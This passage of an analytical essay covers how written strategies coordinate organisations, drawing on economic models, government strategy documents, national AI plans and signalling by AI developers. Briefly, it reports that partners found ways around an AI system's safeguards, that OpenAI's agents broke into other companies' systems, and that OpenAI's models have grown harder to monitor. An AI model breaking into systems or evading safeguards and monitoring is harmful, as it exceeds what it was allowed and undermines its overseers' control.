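Van den Steen argues that the text should state the choice that guides an irreversible decision, rather than the irreversible decision itself. In his example, the American brewer Coors had to decide around 1985 whether to build a large brewery on the East Coast. Building it was irreversible, but it made sense only if Coors meant to sell nationally, so the strategic choice was where to sell. Similarly, an AI developer can't easily undo the construction of a data centre, so it needs to know first what the computing power is for.

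Leaders sometimes have to write a strategy before they know which option is right. Van den Steen shows that even an uninformed choice, which he calls a strategy bet, can help if it matters enough that decisions across the organisation fit together. The bet aligns those decisions, though the direction is no better than one picked at random. Employees also have to believe that the leaders will stick to the bet, and an announcement alone won't convince them.

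### Cases nobody foresaw

Van den Steen describes a strategist who knows the list of questions but not the answers. Suppose hackers attack a hospital network and a government asks an AI developer for a new model that the developer hasn't finished testing. The developer's lawyers, security staff and researchers all have to prepare within hours, and no rule covers the case.

Nobody can write a contract that lists everything that might happen, so people need another way to form matching expectations when something unlisted comes up. In a 1990 essay on corporate culture, the economist David Kreps proposed that an organisation's principles can serve as a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Two friends who lose each other in a museum may both go back to the entrance, even if they would rather wait in the café. A principle likewise doesn't have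 to give the best answer to a new case, as long as it gives the answer that everyone thinks of first.

A principle also gives employees a way to judge their managers. *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture* (Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp, 2012) describes Kreps's account as a theory of relational contracts, understandings that people keep because they value their future dealings. The firm outlives its workers and has to give each of them a reason to make an effort. In an unforeseen case, the manager has made no specific promise, but a worker can still check whether the manager applied the principle. This gives the firm a reason to have few principles and to apply them even where another decision would be slightly better, since every exception makes the next case harder to predict.

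This works only if people read the principle the same way. In the hospital case, "avoid harm" could mean lending the model to protect patients or withholding it because nobody knows what it might do. A ranking of goals would help, but the Charter mostly lacks one. Kreps acknowledged that economists had no framework for the unforeseen, so his account is plausible but not a finished theory.

### What a mistaken text costs

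People go to a focal point because they expect others to be there, whether or not it is the right place. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin worked out what this implies when the public information is wrong. They had central banks and financial markets in mind, but their model fits an organisation with a strategic text quite well.

Suppose that every team in a company has to decide how many months of testing a new model needs. There is a right answer that nobody knows. Everyone has read the same text, which points to some number, and each team also has private evidence of its own. Let α be the precision of the text and β the precision of a team's private evidence, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. Each team wants to be right but also wants to match the others, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on matching. Its best choice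 is

(1 − r) × (its estimate of the right answer) + r × (the average choice it expects from the others).

A team that cared only about being right would give its private evidence the weight β/(α+β). To find what happens when matching matters, suppose all teams give their private evidence some weight *k* and the text the remaining 1 − *k*. The errors in private evidence cancel out across many teams, so each team expects the average choice to be *k* times its own estimate of the right answer plus (1 − *k*) times the text's number. Putting this into the rule above gives

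k = [β/(α+β)] × (1 − r + r × k), and so k = β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r)).

The text gets the rest of the weight, which is

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

Suppose the text and the private evidence are equally precise (α = β = 1) and the text is wrong by six months.

| Weight on matching others (*r*) | Weight each team gives the text | Error in the average choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 months |
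| 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 months |

The text is no more accurate in the last row than in the first, but it has more influence because it is the only thing each team knows the others have read. Each team is acting reasonably given what it expects from the rest. Morris and Shin add that if private evidence takes money or effort to collect, people who rely on the public source have less reason to collect it. In the example, a team that follows the text on testing time might stop running the experiments that would have exposed the mistake.

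It would be too quick to conclude that leaders should write less. Morris and Shin found that making public information more precise can do harm only if *r* is above one half and

β/α > 1 / [(2r − 1)(1 − r)].

The right-hand side has a minimum of 8, at r = 0.75, so the staff's own evidence must be more than eight times as precise as the text for a small improvement in the text to make things worse. With r = 0.75 and β = 10, the damage, measured as the average squared distance between the teams' choices and the right answer, is 0.10 when there is no text. A vague text with α = 1 raises it to 0.13. At α = 5 the damage is back to 0.10, and beyond that the text helps. A board should worry most about this when it writes vaguely about something its engineers understand far better. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to Morris and Shin, argued that their model in fact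 favours transparency.

Matching often benefits an organisation as a whole, because two teams' software has to work together. Morris and Shin's model also leaves out this benefit, since it assumes that one person's gain from matching is another's loss. For other tasks, people should differ. If two research groups are trying to detect deception in an AI model, the company may learn more when they use different methods. Morris and Shin show that people who gain from being different rely more on their private information. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, extended the analysis to more situations and confirmed that a wish to match makes people more sensitive to public information. A leader would therefore do well to be definite about interfaces between teams and leave research methods open.

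### Leaders who learn after they have written

The discussion so far has treated the text as fixed, but its author also keeps learning. In a 2013 article, Bolton and colleagues studied a leader who must choose between holding the organisation together and adapting it to new facts.

One model of leadership has four stages. The leader forms a first view of the environment and states a mission. The followers each get some evidence of their own and act. The leader then receives new information and settles the final strategy, and everyone learns how well it worked. The organisation does best if the followers act alike, their actions fit the final strategy, and that strategy fits the environment. Each follower is too small to affect how well the whole group coordinates, so each tries only to guess the leader's final strategy. Because they have different evidence, they make different guesses and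 their actions diverge.

The leader would like the followers to believe that the mission is final. Once they have acted, though, the leader has a reason to revise it, and they know this in advance. This is a case of time inconsistency, in which a promise is worth making now but not worth keeping when it falls due. Bolton and colleagues conclude that the organisation gains from a somewhat resolute leader, meaning one who trusts the first view more than the evidence warrants. The extra confidence that works best is

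φ(1 − φ)/2 × (precision of the later information),

where φ is the precision of the leader's first view as a share of that precision plus the followers'. The extra confidence is greatest at φ = 1/2, when leader and followers are equally well informed. If the followers know very little, they follow the mission anyway, and if they know a great deal, their own evidence leads them to similar actions.

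In a numerical example, the gain from a leader's stubbornness is small. Suppose the first view, the followers' evidence and the later information all have a precision of 1. On the evidence alone, the leader should weight the first view and the later information equally. But the followers have already moved towards the mission, so even a fully rational leader gives the first view a weight of 0.71. The best weight for the organisation is 0.73, which the leader reaches by overrating the precision of the first view by 12.5%. This reduces the expected loss from 0.735 to 0.733 in the model's units, an improvement of about 0.2%. If the leader ignores the new information completely, the loss rises to 1, which is 36% worse than under a rational leader.

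Bolton and colleagues also show why a contract can't easily replace a leader's resoluteness. A board could threaten to fine the leader for changing course, but once the staff have acted, the board too would prefer the better-informed strategy and would waive the fine. The staff can foresee this, so the threat of a fine doesn't reassure them.

One business example is Sony under Howard Stringer, who backed the Blu-ray disc. Engineers, film producers and shops would each have preferred to invest little until they knew whether the format would last, but it could succeed only if they all invested. Stringer's firmness helped bring them together, but it also discouraged people from exploring other technologies and risked tying the whole company to a losing one.

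In a second version of the model, the leader learns by watching what the followers do. The same organisation can then settle into either of two patterns, provided the leader isn't too sure of the first view and the followers' actions are clear enough to interpret. In the pattern Bolton and colleagues call dictatorial, followers expect the leader to ignore them, so they copy the mission exactly. The leader sees only agreement and has no reason to revise anything. In the other pattern, followers expect the leader to take notice, so they act partly on their own evidence. They coordinate less well, but the organisation adapts better. The dictatorial pattern would be dangerous for an AI developer if its engineers noticed an unexpected risk but kept to the published plan because they assumed nobody above them would change it.

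A written text might ease the tradeoff between coherence and adaptation, although Bolton and colleagues don't model this. In their model, followers' actions diverge because each follower uses private evidence to guess how the leader will revise the mission. If a clause in the text tied revisions to a trigger everyone could see, such as a published test result, followers could all make the same forecast, provided they believed the leader would act on the trigger.

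### Evidence from ordinary organisations

These models show how a text could steer decisions, but not whether texts usually do. Researchers have compared organisations that plan, or that have mission statements, with those that don't, and others have pooled the results in meta-analyses. Studies of planning found the largest effects.

George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, combined 87 correlations from 31 studies and found a positive, statistically significant and moderate relationship between strategic planning and performance. The average study covered 278 organisations, according to PA Times' *Whither Strategic Planning in Public Administration?*. The analysis used a random-effects method, which allows the true relationship to vary between studies. The relationship held for public and private organisations, inside and outside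 the United States. It was strongest where researchers measured how formal the planning was and whether the organisation reached its goals. The evidence for efficiency gains was weaker, and George and his co-authors advise against planning in the hope of achieving them.

An older meta-analysis, *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991), covered 29 samples with 2,496 organisations. It also found modest correlations between planning and performance across nine measures, along with extensive measurement problems.

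The results for mission statements, which are closer to grand-strategy documents, are weaker. *Looking for the value of mission statements* (Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer, 2011) pooled twenty years of research and found a small positive relation with financial performance. Rice Business reports less encouraging results from a review by the marketing professors Vikas Mittal and Shrihari Sridhar. One study they reviewed covered 59 large companies and found that those with a mission statement were no more profitable than the rest. A study of 136 large Canadian companies also found no relationship, and a meta-analysis covering 1,945 companies and managers found that the correlation was statistically zero.

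None of this contradicts Van den Steen. Most of these studies measure only whether a company has a statement, so a sharp choice about which customers to refuse counts the same as a promise to be excellent. If most statements are like the promise, the average effect will be close to zero even if a few statements strongly guide decisions. But this defence is a little too convenient, because it would excuse almost any disappointing average. To support it, somebody would have to sort the statements by content first and then show that the informative ones do better.

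There is some evidence on how a text affects what people do. Bart's *A model of the impact of mission statements on firm performance* used data from 83 large Canadian and American organisations. Employees behaved better where people were committed to the mission and the organisation's structure and policies had been aligned with it, and their behaviour had the most direct link to financial performance. *The Role of Information or The Information from Roles?* (2021) pooled 60 studies of participative budgeting and performance measurement, and found that managers did better at their jobs partly because planning made their roles clearer. Both findings fit the idea that a text works by making clear what people can expect of one another, though the second concerns budgets and targets more than texts.

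These correlations do not prove that the text, or even the planning, caused the better results. Success may come first, since a profitable organisation can afford planners and long discussions. Good management may also improve both planning and performance. If management quality had a correlation of 0.5 with each, this would produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between planning and performance, even if planning had no effect on performance.

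Another problem arises in surveys when the same manager describes the planning and rates the results, since an optimistic manager will tend to score both highly. George and his co-authors found smaller effects in studies that drew on several sources of data, which suggests that this bias accounts for part of the relationship. They also included only studies from journals in one citation index, and journals may be less likely to publish a study that finds no effect. Pooling more studies makes the average more precise but doesn't remove errors they share.

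A leadership team may spend months collecting data and arguing about priorities before it signs a two-page strategy. That work could improve later decisions even without the document, so a correlation between planning and better decisions can't show how much the text contributed. To isolate the text's effect, researchers would have to compare organisations that went through the same discussions, only some of which then issued a text.

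AI developers may not resemble the organisations in these studies. George and his co-authors describe a long-standing objection that planning suits routine work better than complex and changing work. If that is right, the average across municipalities, transit agencies and ordinary firms may overstate what planning does for a company whose main product changes every few months.

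## What written strategies have changed in governments

Governments have written strategies for much longer than AI companies have, and people can compare those strategies with the budgets and archives governments leave. The best-known American examples are two papers behind containment, the policy of stopping the Soviet Union from expanding.

### Containment and the defence budget

George Kennan was running the American embassy in Moscow in February 1946 when Washington asked him to explain recent Soviet behaviour. He answered with a telegram of more than 5,000 words, now known as the Long Telegram. He argued that Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify their rule, so concessions wouldn't win them over. But he thought they would usually back down if they met firm resistance. His main contribution was an explanation that officials in different departments could share, and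 he proposed few specific measures.

James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, circulated Kennan's telegram among senior officers. In 1947 the State Department put Kennan in charge of its new Policy Planning Staff, which helped design the Marshall Plan, about $13 billion of aid to Western Europe. Congress created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency that year. Crediting the telegram with all of this would overstate its influence. President Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey in March 1947 after Britain announced it could no longer pay, and Kennan himself thought Truman's speech promised too much.

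NSC-68 is easier to connect to a budget. Truman ordered a review of policy in January 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan, led the drafting, and Truman received the paper in April. It called for a rapid military build-up but included no cost estimate. Truman's government meant to keep defence spending at about $13 billion a year, and he withheld his approval and asked what the build-up would cost. North Korea invaded the South in June. Truman approved NSC-68 in September, and annual defence spending reached about $50 billion by 1953.

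The most likely explanation is that the Korean War made the money available and NSC-68 influenced how the government spent it. The war alone may not explain the whole increase, because much of the money went to nuclear weapons, American divisions in Europe and other forces that never fought in Korea, and after the armistice spending settled at roughly three times its pre-war level. NSC-68's influence can't be tested, however, and worried officials might have produced a similar list of programs in a few weeks without it.

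*Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time*, by Chin, Skinner and Yoo, describes a similar case under Jimmy Carter. In August 1977 Carter signed a directive that authorised mobile forces for crises anywhere in the world. The Defense Department delayed, and set up the force only in March 1980, after the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### Why containment didn't settle Vietnam

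Critics of grand strategy object that containment gave presidents very little guidance on particular cases, and Vietnam is the usual example. Kennan thought only a few centres of industry mattered to the balance of power: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley, Japan and the Soviet Union. By his reasoning, the United States could let a poor farming country turn communist without losing the Cold War. Nitze's group wrote in NSC-68 that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere", which implies almost any country is worth defending.

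Containment allowed for opposing positions on American involvement in Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson could defend sending combat troops there in 1965 as containment, and a year later Kennan told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he would see no reason for the United States to get involved if it weren't involved already.

The objection is right about the word "containment" but less so about the fuller arguments behind it. Kennan's short list of industrial centres set priorities, and Vietnam was not among them. The sentence in NSC-68 favours intervention everywhere, including Vietnam, but such a rule can't help a president decide how many troops to send or when to stop. Containment gave clearer guidance on larger questions. Nitze's group considered and rejected both isolation and a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and so did every later president of the Cold War.

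### Forty-five years of American strategies

Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon and Ford wrote no comprehensive strategy of the modern kind. The unbroken series begins with Carter's 1977 directive. A 1986 law requires presidents to send Congress a strategy every year, but since George W. Bush they have normally produced one per term.

For their 2023 study in *Texas National Security Review*, political scientists Chin and Skinner and AI engineer Yoo collected all 23 strategies from 1977 to 2022, a total of 899 pages and nearly 16,000 sentences. They used software to count keywords and mentions of countries, and to calculate the share of sentences about each region. They also ran topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together and treat each group as a theme. To judge which regions mattered most, they looked at the order in which each document discusses them.

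US strategy documents have become much broader. Carter's 1977 strategy had 41 sentences and named four countries, while the public strategies since 1987 name 52 on average. Their emphasis also changes with the period. References to terrorism fell from 124 in 2006 to 33 in 2015. "Competition" and related words appeared only a few times in 2015, but 42 times in Donald Trump's 2017 strategy and 90 times in Joe Biden's 2022 strategy. Asia headed the list of regions for the first time in 2015 and stayed there under Trump and Biden, although each had reason to present himself as different from his predecessor.

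This continuity might mean that the strategy documents shape policy, or only that each president faces the same rivals. The timing often supports the second explanation. Biden's interim guidance of March 2021 didn't mention Ukraine. His staff circulated drafts of the full strategy that December, had to rewrite them after Russia invaded, and published a text that mentions Ukraine 31 times. Bush's staff likewise rewrote the 2002 strategy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Other strategies came too late to guide policy. Chin and colleagues describe those of January 1993 and December 2000 as records of what departing presidents had achieved.

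Word counts show what drafters wrote about but not what the government funded, so the study can't show how much any strategy changed government. Trump's 2017 strategy is probably the best candidate for one that did. His national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, had Nadia Schadlow write it soon after she had argued in print for making great-power competition central. The Defense Department's strategy shifted its focus to China and Russia the following year, and Biden kept that focus. Trump seems to have given the strategy less attention. At the launch he said "a principle, realism" instead of "principled realism" and departed from parts of its message.

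### Why drafting by committee produces lists

President Carter's 1977 directive was a settlement between offices, following a review by about 175 people in 11 task forces. Some of Carter's team wanted to consider reducing American forces in Europe and Korea. His adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, who disagreed with them, recalled that the final text followed his own staff and the Defense Department on NATO and Korea, included his staff's plan for a mobile force, and left the dispute over strategic forces unresolved.

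Such settlements grow partly because departments have more to lose from a cut to their own item than to gain from a cut to someone else's. Suppose ten departments each have one item in a draft and readers divide their attention equally among the items. Deleting one item raises the share of each of the others from 10% to about 11%, but its department loses the full 10%. That department has nine times as much at stake as any of the others, so it fights harder. The others may also let it win because their own items could be cut next.

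Benjamin Friedman, a defence-policy analyst, argues in *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that Congress should stop requiring national security strategies. Presidents see no reason to rank their priorities in a public report, because a real ranking would show some officials, legislators, voters and allies that they matter less. Friedman thinks Biden's 2022 strategy lists goals from containing China to suppressing corruption without choosing among them. He also says strategy documents exaggerate threats, and cites Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, who defended making the case in NSC-68 "clearer than truth".

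A shortage of money forced the choices in both of Friedman's exceptions. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower wanted to hold down spending, so his New Look strategy relied on nuclear weapons and favoured the Air Force over the other services. In 2012, after Congress had capped the budget, Barack Obama's Defense Department announced that it would no longer size ground forces for long counterinsurgencies. Friedman concludes that a country's strategy is found in its budget and its leaders' shared ideas, and that both would exist without the documents.

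Defenders of the documents reply that officials learn from writing them. Don Snider, the army officer who prepared Ronald Reagan's 1988 strategy, later said that one purpose of writing it was to reach agreement inside the executive branch. Chin and colleagues note that the text is also meant to "cajole" a sometimes resistant bureaucracy. Eisenhower's strategy came out of an exercise in the summer of 1953 in which three teams each argued for a different policy towards the Soviet Union.

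But Eisenhower's teams argued in secret, under a president who wanted a decision, so their example supports drafting a strategy but not publishing a report every year. Richard Nixon opened relations with China during the period without comprehensive strategies, which also supports Friedman's view. The defenders' best remaining argument is that busy officials won't hold the discussion unless a law sets a deadline.

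### China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Unlike most American strategies, it sets targets with deadlines, which anyone can check later.

| Year | Position | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's leaders | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
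| 2025 | Leading the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The targets imply that the core industry grows about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and about 20% a year after that.

The State Council left most of the work to ministries and local governments. The industry ministry issued a three-year action plan within months. The science ministry picked companies to lead particular fields, including Baidu for self-driving cars and iFlytek for speech, and later approved pilot zones in individual cities. The education ministry approved AI degrees at dozens of universities. Local officials, whose promotions depend on the Communist Party, had good reason to show enthusiasm. Provinces set targets that together exceeded the national one for 2020, and Tianjin alone announced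 a fund of 100 billion yuan.

The plan therefore worked partly as a focal point. A mayor who backed an AI park could expect banks, ministries and superiors to approve, and faced less risk if it failed. The same incentive encouraged waste, since a city could relabel an existing project as AI or announce money it didn't have.

Official figures put China's core AI industry above 500 billion yuan by 2023, well past the target for 2025. These figures don't show how much the plan contributed, because officials can decide what counts as "core", and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing in AI before 2017. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, grew out of a hedge fund and wasn't among the companies the science ministry had picked. The ministries' programmes and the new degrees are much easier to attribute to the plan than the quality of Chinese models is.

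In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, China's State Council shifted its targets from the size of the AI industry to the use of AI. It aims for adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets relate more directly to what hospitals and factories do, although officials must again decide what counts as adoption.

### The American plan of 2025

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits for decades. Most of the text lists tasks for federal agencies, so readers can check it item by item.

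The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) tracks the implementation of all 103 recommendations in the plan. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54, and was working on nine more. Progress on the other 33, almost a third, could not be verified from public information. The administration may have worked on them in secret or not at all.

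| Aim | Order, money or rule | Still missing in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres | Executive order; fast-track status for projects in Virginia and Ohio | Evidence of shorter permitting times |
| Data centres on federal land | Four sites in a first round; talks on a lease at Savannah River | A completed data centre |
| A stronger power grid | About $1.9 billion on offer for transmission; federal order to six grid operators to justify or reform their connection rules | Evidence of new transmission capacity |
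| Exports of American AI | Executive order; 78 applications | Named export packages and financing |
| A financial market for computing power | No federal market | The market itself |
| Stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA | The 2024 rules for federally funded research | A replacement with the enforcement the plan asked for |

The record is strongest for recommendations that a department can carry out by publishing something, and weaker for those that depend on construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. A tally counts a request for comments the same as a power line, so "a majority of recommendations made progress" is true but not very informative. The Wilson Center itself says the next review should look for trained workers and shorter delivery times.

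The plan also gets credit for decisions that others had already made. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the plan came out. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* dates the orders on data centres and exports to 23 July 2025, the same day as the plan. Trump's staff evidently prepared the orders and the plan together, so the plan didn't cause the orders. Stronger evidence of the plan's influence comes from later work, such as about $50 million in retraining grants and the Justice Department's task force of January 2026, which challenges state AI laws that the administration considers obstructive.

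The US AI Action Plan did not anticipate a case that arose in June 2026, when the administration temporarily limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The plan made both exports and security priorities, but its 103 recommendations offer no obvious way to choose between them. A month later, Whitford and Dress (2026) concluded in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan and created uncertainty in the market.

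### Whether the United States has a national strategy for AI

Mazarr and Agachi argued in November 2025 that the Action Plan covers AI as a technology but lacks a strategy for the country AI is about to change. They accept that it usefully lists short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages in AI. But they expect AI to affect growth and national power as it spreads through thousands of tasks in business, education, government and war, so a government that plans only for better models and more data centres will miss much of the problem.

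People who debate American policy have trouble saying what the strategy is, though a defender of the plan could argue, as Friedman believes, that a country can act coherently without one master text. For a debate among Harvard students, described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the organisers had to define the strategy in advance as four separate documents. Even the America First Policy Institute, a sympathetic think tank, saw a gap. Its paper *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026) calls for a comprehensive text.

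In August 2026 the White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires after each National Security Strategy. It covers science and technology in general and guides federal research towards national security. It acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about how and when some fast-moving technologies will affect security. That uncertainty is a reason to have a strategy, but acknowledging it does little to supply one.

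By early December 2026, no national strategy for superintelligence, in the researchers' sense or Trump's, had appeared in public. The White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* comes closest by title, but it is a website. Its opening repeats the AI Action Plan's claim about a race for "global dominance", replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The administration has mostly created and renamed offices. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, religious groups and the public. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with three other officials, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead*. The force adopted a charter in mid-October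 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counted from the charter's adoption, the 120 days in Stan's title end in mid-February 2027.

The Justice Department set up a task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Eight days later the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but existing programmes and partnerships continue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

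On 3 December, the Force and the signatories of the White House accord agreed on more substantive deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January as well. These deadlines put the accord into practice, but it still lacks a trigger clause.

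ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes a more complete text from a much lower level of government. In November the Air Force command that develops and buys the service's equipment published a "Data and Super Intelligence Strategy" and a companion plan. The plan has four phases, all within the command's own control: cataloguing its data and AI uses, assigning responsibilities, training staff, and equipping them more widely. The command must meet the criteria for each phase before it starts the next, and it must review the strategy at least once a year.

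## What publishing a strategy tells outsiders

Outsiders have less evidence about an AI company than about a government, because they rarely see the company's budgets, staffing or unreleased models. Recruits, investors and regulators who read its strategy mostly want to know what kind of developer wrote it, such as whether it would hold back a product to fix a fault. But a reckless developer could have written the same sentences as a cautious one.

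### When a signal separates the cautious from the reckless

A costly signal is an act that shows intentions because an actor without them would find it too expensive. Suppose being trusted is worth *B* to a developer, through easier recruiting, more customers and friendlier lawmakers. The signal works when

cost to a cautious developer < B < cost to a reckless developer.

Suppose a developer gains 10 if outsiders believe it is cautious, and it can convince them by admitting inspectors. A cautious developer would lose 4 in staff time and leaked secrets, so it would come out 6 ahead. A reckless one would lose 15, because the inspectors would also find practices it would have to give up, and end up 5 behind. Only the cautious developer admits inspectors, so outsiders can tell the two apart.

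Now suppose that publishing a text about safety costs either developer 1. Each gains 9 if readers believe it, so both publish, and readers cannot use the text to tell which developer is which. Such a text is close to cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still inform readers who want the same thing as the author.

The value of trust, B, matters as much as the costs. If B rises to 20, perhaps because the developer is about to sell shares, the reckless developer will admit inspectors too, so outsiders can't use their presence to tell the two kinds of developer apart. If B falls to 3, even the cautious developer won't admit them.

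A signal usually shifts a reader's estimate of how likely a developer is to be cautious without settling it, because real developers don't fall into two types with known costs. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be cautious or reckless, and expects 90% of cautious developers but only 30% of reckless ones to admit inspectors. If the developer admits inspectors, the reader's estimate that it is cautious rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If the reader expects 95% of cautious developers and 90% of reckless ones to publish a safety document, publication raises the estimate from 50% to only 51%.

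### Paying now and paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways for a state's leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands with a public threat or promise, because voters at home will punish them if they back down. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war because the prospect of punishment at home may keep them from backing down.

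Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. Sunk costs can reveal a leader's intentions without constraining what the leader does next, because the money is gone either way. Tied hands reveal those intentions only because they constrain the leader's later choices.

Staff, customers and lawmakers can punish an AI developer for breaking a promise only if they notice. Suppose a developer gains 10 from making a promise and loses 20 if outsiders catch it breaking that promise. A cautious developer has a 20% chance of breaking it, and a reckless one 75%. If outsiders notice every breach, the expected loss is 4 for the cautious developer and 15 for the reckless one, so only the cautious one makes the promise. If they notice only half, the expected losses fall to 2 and 7.5, and both developers make it,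 so outsiders can't use the promise to tell them apart. A vague promise creates the same problem, because nobody can show that the developer broke it.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from 2023, applies this reasoning to AI and splits the costs into four kinds.

- A developer ties its hands when it publicly promises to test its models in a certain way and would be embarrassed to drop the tests.
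- It sinks costs when it builds a testing facility, which it has to pay for whatever happens later.
- It pays installment costs when the price comes due over time, as it does for a company that keeps inspectors in its offices year after year.
- Reducible costs come at the start, but the developer can earn them back. Tools for seeing inside a model might cost 15, of which a cautious developer recovers 11 by using them on every model it builds. A reckless developer that leaves them on the shelf recovers nothing.

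CSET's example of installment costs is Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released something similar. The brief contrasts this with the corner-cutting that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to provoke. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Claude's delay also illustrates CSET's warning that signals can be noisy, since outsiders can't easily tell a model held back for safety from one that isn't ready.

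### OpenAI's words and OpenAI's acts

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The text is only a few paragraphs long, so we can apply the test line by line.

| Line in the text | Cost to the author | Would a reckless developer do the same? |
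|---|---|---|
| AI should empower people and leave them in control | Almost none | Yes |
| Superintelligence needs evolving limits relative to people | None until somebody sets a limit | Yes, since the text gives no figure or date |
| Developers should demonstrate safeguards before each capability threshold | Testing and delay, once a shared standard exists | Probably, while no standard exists |
| Perplexity should help define the thresholds, and the first should turn on monitorability | Some, because critics can quote it | Less readily, if its own models are hard to monitor |
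| Better no superintelligence than one that ends human control | Reputation, if anyone can show a breach | Yes, if it judges for itself what counts as control |
| OpenAI paused its most capable models in September | Lost time; the text gives no figure | Possibly, under enough pressure |
| OpenAI is publishing its perplexity data | Information handed to rivals | Possibly, if the data flatter it |

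Newspapers quoted the fifth line, which ranks control above building superintelligence. The signatories of the White House accord did not commit to that priority. But OpenAI doesn't say who decides when humanity has surrendered control, so a company that wanted to continue could always conclude that humanity still had it.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading projects might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. In November 2025 the company wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, according to Das's *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (2025). Altman called the latest proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

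The fourth line has more content. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Monitorability is how reliably people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI admits that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so a threshold based on monitorability could delay its own next model. A proposal that might hurt its author soon is better evidence than one about the distant future, though OpenAI's proposal takes effect only if other developers agree to it.

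The two acts look stronger than the words because OpenAI has already given something up for them. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems in July, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman saying that month that the break-in had forced an earlier pause in training. By September OpenAI therefore had a strong motive to prevent another break-in, whatever its long-term intentions. Suppose the two kinds of developer lose 4 and 15 by pausing, as before, and either would have lost 8 from another break-in. The reckless developer's net loss from pausing is then only 7, which is less than B, so it pauses too. Outsiders would have learned more from a pause before any incident.

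The perplexity data have a different weakness. OpenAI can't take them back or recover any advantage it gave up by publishing them, but a reckless developer would lose no more by doing the same than a cautious one. A company that is ahead may gain, since the figures that help rivals also impress investors and recruits. The data may be most useful later, if OpenAI keeps publishing them, because outsiders will be able to check whether it slows down when its own criterion requires it to. Developers would all have to use the same test text, because a model's perplexity depends on the text it predicts. Even then, a developer could lower its model's perplexity by training on that text.

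### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

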